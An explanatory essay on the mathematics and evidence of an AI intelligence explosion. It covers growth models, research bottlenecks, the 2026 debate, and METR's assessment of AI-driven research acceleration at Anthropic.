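Here A measures how good AI is, and dA/dt is how fast it is improving. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how much the current level of AI affects the speed of improvement. Doubling A doubles that speed when r is 1 and more than doubles it when r is above 1.

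Suppose A = 1 at the start and k = 1. For r = 2, dividing both sides by A² and integrating gives 1 − 1/A = t, so A = 1/(1 − t). The same method gives A = (1 + t/2)² for r = 0.5 and A = e^t for r = 1.

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

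Of the three cases, only r = 2 makes A reach infinity, at t = 1. The first doubling takes half a unit of time, the next a quarter and the one after that an eighth, so infinitely many doublings fit into one unit. With r = 1, every doubling takes about 0.69 units. With r = 0.5, A never stops growing, but each doubling takes about 41 percent longer than the one before.

The values in the three columns are fairly close at t = 0.5. Even with r = 2, A has reached only 10 after nine tenths of the time before the singularity. Someone living through explosive growth would have little reason to suspect it for most of that time, especially if A were hard to measure.

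The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field thinks A would become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), he compares these models to models in physics, where a singularity often means that some effect missing from the equations must take over before that point. The equation could still describe much of the rise well, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of bacteria in a dish that eventually fills up.

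### Where the exponent comes from

The value of r decides everything here, and one can derive it from the economics of ideas. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model in which the speed of technical progress depends on the number of researchers and on what people already know. In Ord's notation it is:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β, which is greater than 0, accounts for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

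With a fixed number of researchers, this model doesn't even produce exponential growth. Jones attributed steady technological progress to population growth, which kept supplying more researchers.

AI can supply its own researchers. If A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power, and a company has a fixed amount C of computing power for research, the amount of AI labour is L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

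dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of research slows it.

If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, then r = 1.4. Doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, which alone would make progress about 1.74 times as fast, but harder ideas reduce that to 1.32 times. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 percent as long as the last, and efficiency in the equation reaches infinity after a little over four times the length of the first doubling. If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.7, then r = 0.8. Twice as many researchers would then make progress only 1.41 times as fast, and harder ideas reduce that to 0.87 times the old speed. Each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, so there is no explosion, even though AI does all the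 research.

Other authors, including Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025, use r for λ/β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats Eth and Davidson's r as the ratio of the result's growth rate to the growth rate of research inputs. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. The threshold is 1 in both versions, but the first example above has r = 1.4 in Ord's notation and r = 2 in Eth and Davidson's.

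The values of λ and β in AI research are uncertain, and λ may not even be constant. The standard model assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a hundred of them or a hundred billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this assumption implausible, but still concludes that automated research would probably lead to an explosion.

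### An explosion in software alone

Eth and Davidson argued that fully automated AI research might set off what they called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone, with no more chips. This is the most direct route to a breakout, because a company can change its training code without building a factory, and outsiders might notice little more than busy data centres.

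Davidson and Houlden (2025) modelled such an explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* The outcome depends particularly on four things: how much faster software improves as soon as the automated researchers start work, the returns to software research, the loss from having so many researchers work in parallel, and how far software is from the best that is physically achievable. The last can matter a great deal, because if software could only become ten times as efficient, even a very fast explosion would soon end.

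In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a self-described rough research note, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider three possible feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, improves chip technology or expands chip production. A breakout within months would have to rely mostly on software, since designing and making new chips takes much longer.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several feedback loops working together. Progress in each research sector makes the others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, which would then run more AI researchers. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if the combined feedback outweighs the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to recent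 trends in AI, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation of the other sectors produced a singularity within six years. They found that bottlenecks didn't overturn this result as long as the automation of tasks advanced quickly enough.

The 5 percent figure suggests that a software explosion could get enough help from the rest of the economy without robots running every factory. But the six-year figure assumes that software research is fully automated, and it isn't an estimate of when that will happen. The "singularity" is also a point where the growth equations reach infinity, and Ord has a serious objection to taking such points at face value.

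Ord also notes that this kind of model describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, because A measures only how efficiently the AI runs. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself smarter. That seems right if the AI can already do all the research. If it can't, the remaining tasks will limit how much extra copies speed up the research, and the model may overestimate the explosion.

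### What changes when improvement comes in rounds

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain in A immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, someone has to find an improvement, train a system that contains it and put that system to work before it can contribute to the next one. Ord compares this to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two were 30 metres apart, the noise would rise in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Engineers can ignore delays that short, but a round of AI development can last months or years.

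Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum above zero, there can be no singularity, however much each round achieves, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

When r = 2, A reaches infinity at t = 1 in continuous time, but it never does if each round takes a full year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years, and it would still be finite after a thousand years. The time A takes to double shrinks from a year in the first round to an average of about five weeks in the fifth. Even a steeply falling doubling time therefore doesn't show that a singularity is coming.

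A singularity requires generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, they shrink too slowly. A hundred rounds take a little over five years, a thousand take about seven and a half, and the total keeps rising without limit. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time and A rises past every limit. It can therefore occur even if each round adds only a fixed amount to A, but not if generation times shrink too slowly, however large the gains per round.

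He also shows that the usual equation leaves out a kind of growth between exponential and singular. If dA/dt = A log A, for example, A grows as an exponential of an exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. This might happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number grew. Ord later discovered that Kurzweil had preferred this equation in 2003 because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Such growth is a rare borderline case in the continuous model, but we should expect it if the rounds have a minimum length and the loop is strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth.

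### Solomonoff's four years, with a floor

In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which each round takes less time than the last. Suppose engineers double computing speed every two years, and AI then takes over their work. After the first two years, the AI engineers run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, and the one after that takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4, speed becomes infinite after four years.

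Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because the AI engineers still have to wait for somebody to make and test the new chips. (Three months would be astonishingly fast for chips, but the arithmetic is the same for any floor.)

| Years since AI took over | Speed without a floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
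| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 4.75 | – | 256 |

The floor changes nothing for the first 3.75 years, by the end of which the machines are 16 times as fast as at the start. After that, it limits growth to four doublings a year, which is ordinary exponential growth instead of a singularity. A year later the machines are 256 times as fast as at the start.

AI could shorten research cycles considerably, but Ord expects each kind of cycle to have some minimum length. An AI agent might rewrite the software that manages its own tools in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same. Better pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a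 different model, also finds that the length of the development cycle limits the acceleration once research is going very fast.

The length of the shortest possible round matters much more than whether a minimum exists. If the shortest round in Solomonoff's example took one day, speed would have grown about a thousandfold after just under four years. It would then double every day, growing another billionfold in the following month, unless something else stopped it. Ord's theorem rules out infinity, but anyone claiming that nothing dramatic will happen would need evidence about how long the rounds actually are.

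He describes the likely course of an explosion in phases. At first AI improves exponentially, at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over more of the research, each round of improvement gets shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. Once the rounds are as short as they can get, growth settles into a new and much steeper exponential. Finally it slows as AI approaches a ceiling, so the whole rise forms an S-curve.

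An intelligence explosion might stop short of the highest possible intelligence. It might stop at the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or because the AI lacks the data to learn some skill. It might stall even earlier because of a weakness in the system that began it. Ord warns against assuming, as writers sometimes do, that an explosion would end with something close to a perfect reasoner. Two explosions could end at quite different levels, and one that started from a flawed design might leave AI far better than people at mathematics but still poor at work where answers are hard to check.

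### Sudden without a singularity

Modis expects every natural growth process to follow an S-curve, and on Ord's account, too, the final shape is an S-curve. But the middle of the curve can be very steep, and people have to live through it at the normal pace of human life.

Ord stresses that growth could be dangerously fast even without a singularity. Suppose AI made research ten times as fast but the curve kept its old shape. Each year would bring a decade of progress. A government elected for four years would face forty years of progress in one term, and a law that took two years to pass would be twenty years out of date. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would have a lead worth two and a half years at the old pace. All of this could happen without r being above 1, and even if the growth rate did not keep rising after the first jump in speed.

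Whether such a speed-up counts as a breakout depends on where AI stands when it begins and how far away the ceiling is. If research became ten times as fast when AI was already doing most of a laboratory's work, reaching superintelligence might take two years instead of twenty. With a short minimum generation time and a distant ceiling, it could take less than a year without any quantity becoming infinite.

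People might not recognise an explosion while it was happening. Ord shows that if some measure of AI rose by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, it would never reach infinity, even if the pattern continued. Many people who saw those figures would conclude that it was heading for a singularity. A strong feedback loop could also run out of improvements shortly after someone measured it, and a weak one could strengthen. Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the rounds were getting shorter.

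The choice of measure can also mislead people. Suppose an engineer tracks how long a machine runs between failures. If the machine stops failing, that figure becomes infinite, even though its reliability has only risen from, say, 99.9 to 100 percent. METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete is somewhat similar. A system that never failed at METR's kind of task would have an infinite score but might still be unable to learn from experience as a human employee does.

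The explosion might also happen across several laboratories rather than within one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and finds a threshold above which improvements amplify themselves. In a version of the model where several organisations share their improvements, the group can cross this threshold even though no member would do so alone. Each company could then correctly find that its own feedback loop was too weak to run away, yet publish a result that strengthened the other companies' loops.

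## What could prevent or slow a breakout?

Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Critics doubt that the gains will continue or come quickly, because research also needs new ideas, chips to test them on and time to run the tests.

### Thorstad on sustained growth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that defenders of an intelligence explosion haven't adequately supported their assumption that growth will stay fast through many generations of machines. Self-improving machines would need such growth to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and evidence about the first few generations is little help in predicting the rest. He doesn't address the weaker claim that AI will speed up the economy.

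Chalmers's argument needs about fifty successive gains of 10 percent. If the first ten went as he expects but each later gain were half the size of the one before, intelligence would level off at a little under three times its starting level. His comparison of Turing with an average human concerns differences within the human range, so it is at best evidence about the beginning of the process.

Thorstad also gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physical resources are limited. Performance on many tasks rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Chess programs, for example, have needed exponentially more computing power to gain rating points at a steady rate. He thinks the claim that a singularity will happen is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that Chalmers and Bostrom don't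 provide it.

This is a strong argument against being confident of an explosion, but a weaker one for being confident that there won't be one. A government deciding whether to prepare needs to estimate the probability, and a lack of evidence for a claim doesn't make it very improbable. Since Thorstad wrote, economists have tried to replace the informal arguments with measurements, starting with how quickly research gets harder.

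### How fast ideas get harder to find

In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity across the US economy had halved about every 13 years.

The figure for chips still allows an explosion. Chips went through roughly 21 doublings in that time, so each doubling made the next only about 15 percent harder. In Jones's equation, with λ = 1, that is a β of about 0.2. If each doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, as it might when the researchers are programs, progress would have accelerated enormously. The same method gives a β of about 3 for the whole US economy, where each doubling of productivity makes the next about eight times harder, which is too large an increase for a loop with λ of at most 1 to overcome.

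Some economists doubt that ideas are getting harder to find. The Economic Innovation Group describes work by Teresa Fort and colleagues that uses more than four decades of data from US firms. The work distinguishes how well research spending produces ideas from how well ideas produce growth. If ideas now produce less growth, growth per researcher can fall even though researchers find as many ideas as before. An AI company might likewise get less sales growth from each idea while its laboratory finds ideas as easily as before.

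Estimates for AI research fall on both sides of the threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing studies of software imply slowing progress if a fixed human staff does the research and no other feedback helps. AI labour could prevent that slowdown if it adds enough feedback. In their model of a software explosion, Davidson and Houlden estimate that efficiency doubles between 0.4 and 3.6 times for each doubling of research effort, with a central value of 1.2, just above the threshold of 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson) argues that software probably improves fast enough to outpace the growth in effort it requires.

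The range is wide partly because outsiders don't know how much research the companies do. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700, or about nine and a half doublings of efficiency. If research effort doubled every year, efficiency doubled about 1.35 times for each doubling of effort, which is enough for an explosion. If effort tripled every year, the figure is 0.85, which is not enough. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for experiments to settle the matter.

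Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects friction to weaken the loop in ways such estimates miss. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that adding agents and compute to a problem brings more loss and repetition. He also cites the "complexity brake" of Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, who thought each advance in understanding intelligence would make the next one harder. This is plausible, but it leaves the strength of the brake unknown.

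### When researchers multiply and chips do not

Suppose an AI laboratory has a hundred researchers who each think of one good experiment a week, and enough chips to run a hundred experiments a week. If the laboratory adds 9,900 AI researchers, it will have 10,000 proposals a week. The extra researchers can help choose the best ones, but the laboratory will still be able to run only a hundred.

Economists describe less extreme cases with a formula that combines labour L and compute K. With equal weights, it is:

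Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is below zero, a shortage of compute eventually limits progress, however much labour there is. If ρ is above zero, enough labour can make up for any shortage. Here is what happens to the pace when compute stays fixed and K, L and Y all start at 1:

| Labour multiplied by | ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
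|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 24 | about 250,000 |
| no limit | 2 | 32 | no limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson uses the middle case and finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. That ceiling would stop a runaway loop, but a laboratory that got close to it could still make about thirty years of progress in one year, so this version of the objection hardly rules out a breakout. With ρ = −1, however, automated research could never go more than twice as fast.

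The best direct attempt to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research is Whitfill and Wu (2025), *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Labour and compute are good substitutes (ρ above zero) in its baseline model, but poor ones in a second model that accounts for how large the leading AI models have become.

The two models differ in how they measure a laboratory's compute. If a laboratory gets a hundred times as much compute while a leading AI model comes to need a hundred times as much, the laboratory can't run any more full-scale experiments than before. This counts as a large increase in compute in the baseline model but as no increase in the second. Which model is right depends on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large AI models. If they predict it well, many AI researchers could make progress with small, carefully designed experiments.

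OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff. Agents seem able to replace some compute, but this doesn't show that they could replace most of it. Even with ρ = −1, 75 percent more labour would make up for losing 30 percent of the compute, and the ceiling would still be a factor of two.

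A shortage of chips might not be permanent either. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the slower feedback loops through chip design and production might drive an explosion even if the software loop were too weak to do so.

### Tests, data and judgement

Some experiments take a long time however clever the experimenter is. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that search for improvements by choosing hypotheses and testing them. More intelligent agents choose better, but their tests take just as long. An agent that chose perfectly finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and in 902 when each test took a hundred times longer.

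The simulation assumes that intelligence can't make a test shorter or unnecessary. But a better chemist can sometimes shorten a test, or skip it by working out on paper that the reaction will fail. Luuk accepts that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital fields, which include most research on AI software. Slow physical tests would therefore delay new medicines and chip factories more than they would delay better training code.

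A full AI training run can take months, which is one source of Ord's minimum generation time. High-quality data may also run short. Cunningham and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that most algorithmic progress has the same effect as more data, which would ease that shortage. They also point out that past improvements in algorithms depended on growing compute, and that a lack of power or capital may slow that growth.

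For now, human researchers are also a bottleneck. If they still had to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, research could never go more than ten times faster, even if AI did the rest instantly. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, but soon dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. They also spent less than half of their budget for AI use.

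METR found a similar weakness on a narrower task, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that people have spent about $2,500 on each 1 percent gain in speed. With up to $10,000 each, the best two of six AI models increased the speed by about 1 and 1.5 percent. But the models started from a program that people had already improved 78 times, so the easy gains were gone.

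This bottleneck is easing quickly. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23 percent in March. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, the core ideas behind OpenAI's latest models still came mostly from people. One researcher told the company that he was still better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure that this would last.

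### The dispute of 2026

In September 2026, Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to take over its own development eventually, but thinks diminishing returns would still prevent an explosion unless someone made a major conceptual breakthrough. Part of his evidence is that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments.

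Those two numbers alone would produce a shortfall of about the size he gives. If the number of experiments grows as a power of AI effort, the exponent is log 1.6 / log 124, or about 0.1, so doubling the effort yields only 7 percent more experiments. This exponent corresponds to λ in Jones's equation, and λ has to exceed β for the loop to sustain itself. If β were 0.5, λ would have to be more than five times as large, and if β were 1, more than ten times as large.

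However, tokens are a poor measure of how much research effort has grown. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the median researcher hardly used agents at the start of the year, so the 124-fold increase started from very little use. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. If an agent's day counted the same as a person's, total effort would have grown only about fourfold. The exponent would then be about 0.33, and the loop would need to be 1.5 to 3 times stronger instead of 5 to 10. Counting experiments is also a flawed measure, because it ignores their quality and a chip shortage can limit their number.

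Naam has stronger evidence for his argument about large teams of agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that extra agents mostly let a company solve more problems at once, and that they help much less with harder ones. In the clearest experiments he found, each tenfold increase in the number of agents added the same gain or a smaller one. By contrast, a recent model by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. If returns are logarithmic, a loop driven only by more copies can't sustain itself. Naam admits that there is little data, and teams of more capable agents may do better.

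The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reach a similar conclusion by looking at spending. According to Noah Smith, who published both of Naam's posts on his blog Noahpinion, they found that AI progress has accelerated but that each further unit of progress has cost more. They also fitted an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. An explosion is still possible if AI labour grows faster than costs. Most of that labour is also very new, so past spending is weak evidence about its effects.

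Cunningham and colleagues put the loop much closer to the threshold. Suppose, in their model, that 1 percent better algorithms make AI 0.5 percent more capable, and that each 1 percent gain in capability speeds up algorithmic progress by 0.8 percent. Multiplying these gives the loop a strength of 0.4. Existing algorithms also affect how quickly people find new ones. If that effect has a strength of 0.5, the total is 0.9, but it must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself.

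They then calibrate the model with Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The loop would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents launched. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, that would make research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, compared with the roughly 7 times needed. On this estimate, the loop would have to be about 1.7 times stronger to sustain itself, and they see evidence that it is strengthening.

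The estimate relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity, which could easily be exaggerated. In a METR note (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose". They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also distinguish an explosion in the narrow skills of AI research from one in the broader abilities that would change the economy.

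Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thinks Naam's side underestimates how suddenly AI can master a field. In the passages Smith quotes, Patel uses mathematics as his example. Models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but in 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles this kind of mathematics because both reward persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and both produce results that can be checked. He adds that today's AI works about ten times as fast as a person and never has to stop, so each automated researcher would do about fifty times as much work in a week as a person.

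The weak point in the comparison is that a new training method can be much harder to check than a formal proof. A computer can check a proof with little computing power, but a company may have to train a very expensive model to find out whether a new method works at full scale. Patel's fifty weeks of work per week would then leave experiments waiting for chips. His argument is much stronger if small experiments reliably predict full-scale results, so it depends on the question on which Whitfill and Wu's two models differ.

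Opinion has nevertheless been moving toward his view. In November, METR attributed most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that several forecasters then shortened their timelines. Christiano, who argued for a gradual takeoff in 2018, now expects very rapid progress very soon.

### An explosion that never runs away

A breakout can still happen even if an objection rules out a self-sustaining explosion. Suppose software efficiency used to double every year, and full automation makes research ten times faster, so the first doubling takes a tenth of a year. If λ = 0.35 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 11 percent longer than the one before, so progress gradually slows. Even so, efficiency doubles about seven times in the first year and four times in the second, reaching a thousand times its original level after 20 months. A self-sustaining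 loop can be much slower. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 5 percent less time than the one before, the same thousandfold gain would take eight years.

Thorstad, Naam, and Garicano and Imas mostly give reasons to doubt that the loop can sustain itself. Even if they are right, research might speed up greatly when AI first takes over all of it. A shortage of chips could limit that first speedup, but the limit might be anywhere from twofold to thirtyfold or more. Long training runs and physical tests limit the speed of progress even when the feedback is strong enough for an explosion.

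Davidson has estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, allowing for the possibility that the loop fizzles out. *the ai explosion might never happen*, a post on LessWrong, reports his median as 2.9 years, with an 80 percent chance that the time falls between ten months and twelve and a half years.

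## What do the measurements of 2025 and 2026 show?

Davidson's estimate, like most earlier ones, depends on guesses about what happens inside AI companies, because the companies publish little of the relevant data. In August 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of that data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's findings are the best evidence so far that a feedback loop is under way, but they cover only one company, and METR could publish only part of its evidence.

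### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on each stage of training, including the computing power used, the benchmark scores of unreleased models and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. The team equaled about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and took no payment from Anthropic. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

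METR's main published measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, such as those a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned progress may not have sped up in the same way on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define.

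The figure of 1.9 also depends on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and make 1.9 too high, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

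METR had enough data on training compute to be confident that faster growth in Anthropic's compute didn't cause the acceleration. Compute was the obvious alternative explanation because more of it usually produces better models. But steady growth in compute can explain only steady progress, so that growth would have had to speed up to explain a doubling of the pace.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. This is a much weaker finding than the rise in the scores. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are among the material Anthropic removed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the full version.

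Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and that its fully autonomous contributions mattered less. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The loop in which AI improves AI therefore still depends on people, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

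METR also looked for the bottlenecks that sceptics expect. It found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would stop progress over the next twelve months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times in eleven weeks as it received more detailed information. It isn't confident in its present view, which might well have changed again with another week.

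### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

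McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other companies how to go faster. This is a reasonable concern, since a report on the danger of rapid progress could speed that progress up. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, possibly in the largest such sale ever. Investors might like evidence of rapid progress, while regulators might see it as a reason to step in, so it is hard to know which way the company's interests would have influenced its redactions.

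In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence is more convincing than the published scores. He may be right, but a reader who doubts METR's judgement cannot test this.

### What the companies have claimed

Anthropic's statements moved closer to METR's conclusion over the year. In a February risk report, the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that report in May and agreed with the conclusion, but thought the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small and coarse to show much, and it had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

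The public version of Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

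In September, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in the technical document it published with Claude Opus 5.5. In early November, it said in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

According to Cotra, crossing this threshold requires that capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI plausibly be the reason. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's central estimate supports her, but the result depends on which earlier rate is used for comparison. METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained earlier rate was a quarter higher than the one METR used, the ratio of the new rate to the old would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

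In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The share is hard to extrapolate, though, because the last few percent of the work may be much harder to automate than the first quarter.

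OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks and completes ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

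None of these figures measures how fast research is going, since the work left to people may still set the pace.

### Why the public index looks steady

Epoch AI's own index covers models from all the leading companies, and it shows no comparable acceleration over the past year. The highest score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch estimates the trend since 2024 at 14 or 15 points a year, depending on the period.

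One difference is that METR could include unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz writes that the released models alone could be read as showing an unchanged trend with a single jump at Mythos. The newest internal models make that reading less plausible and raise the estimated acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9.

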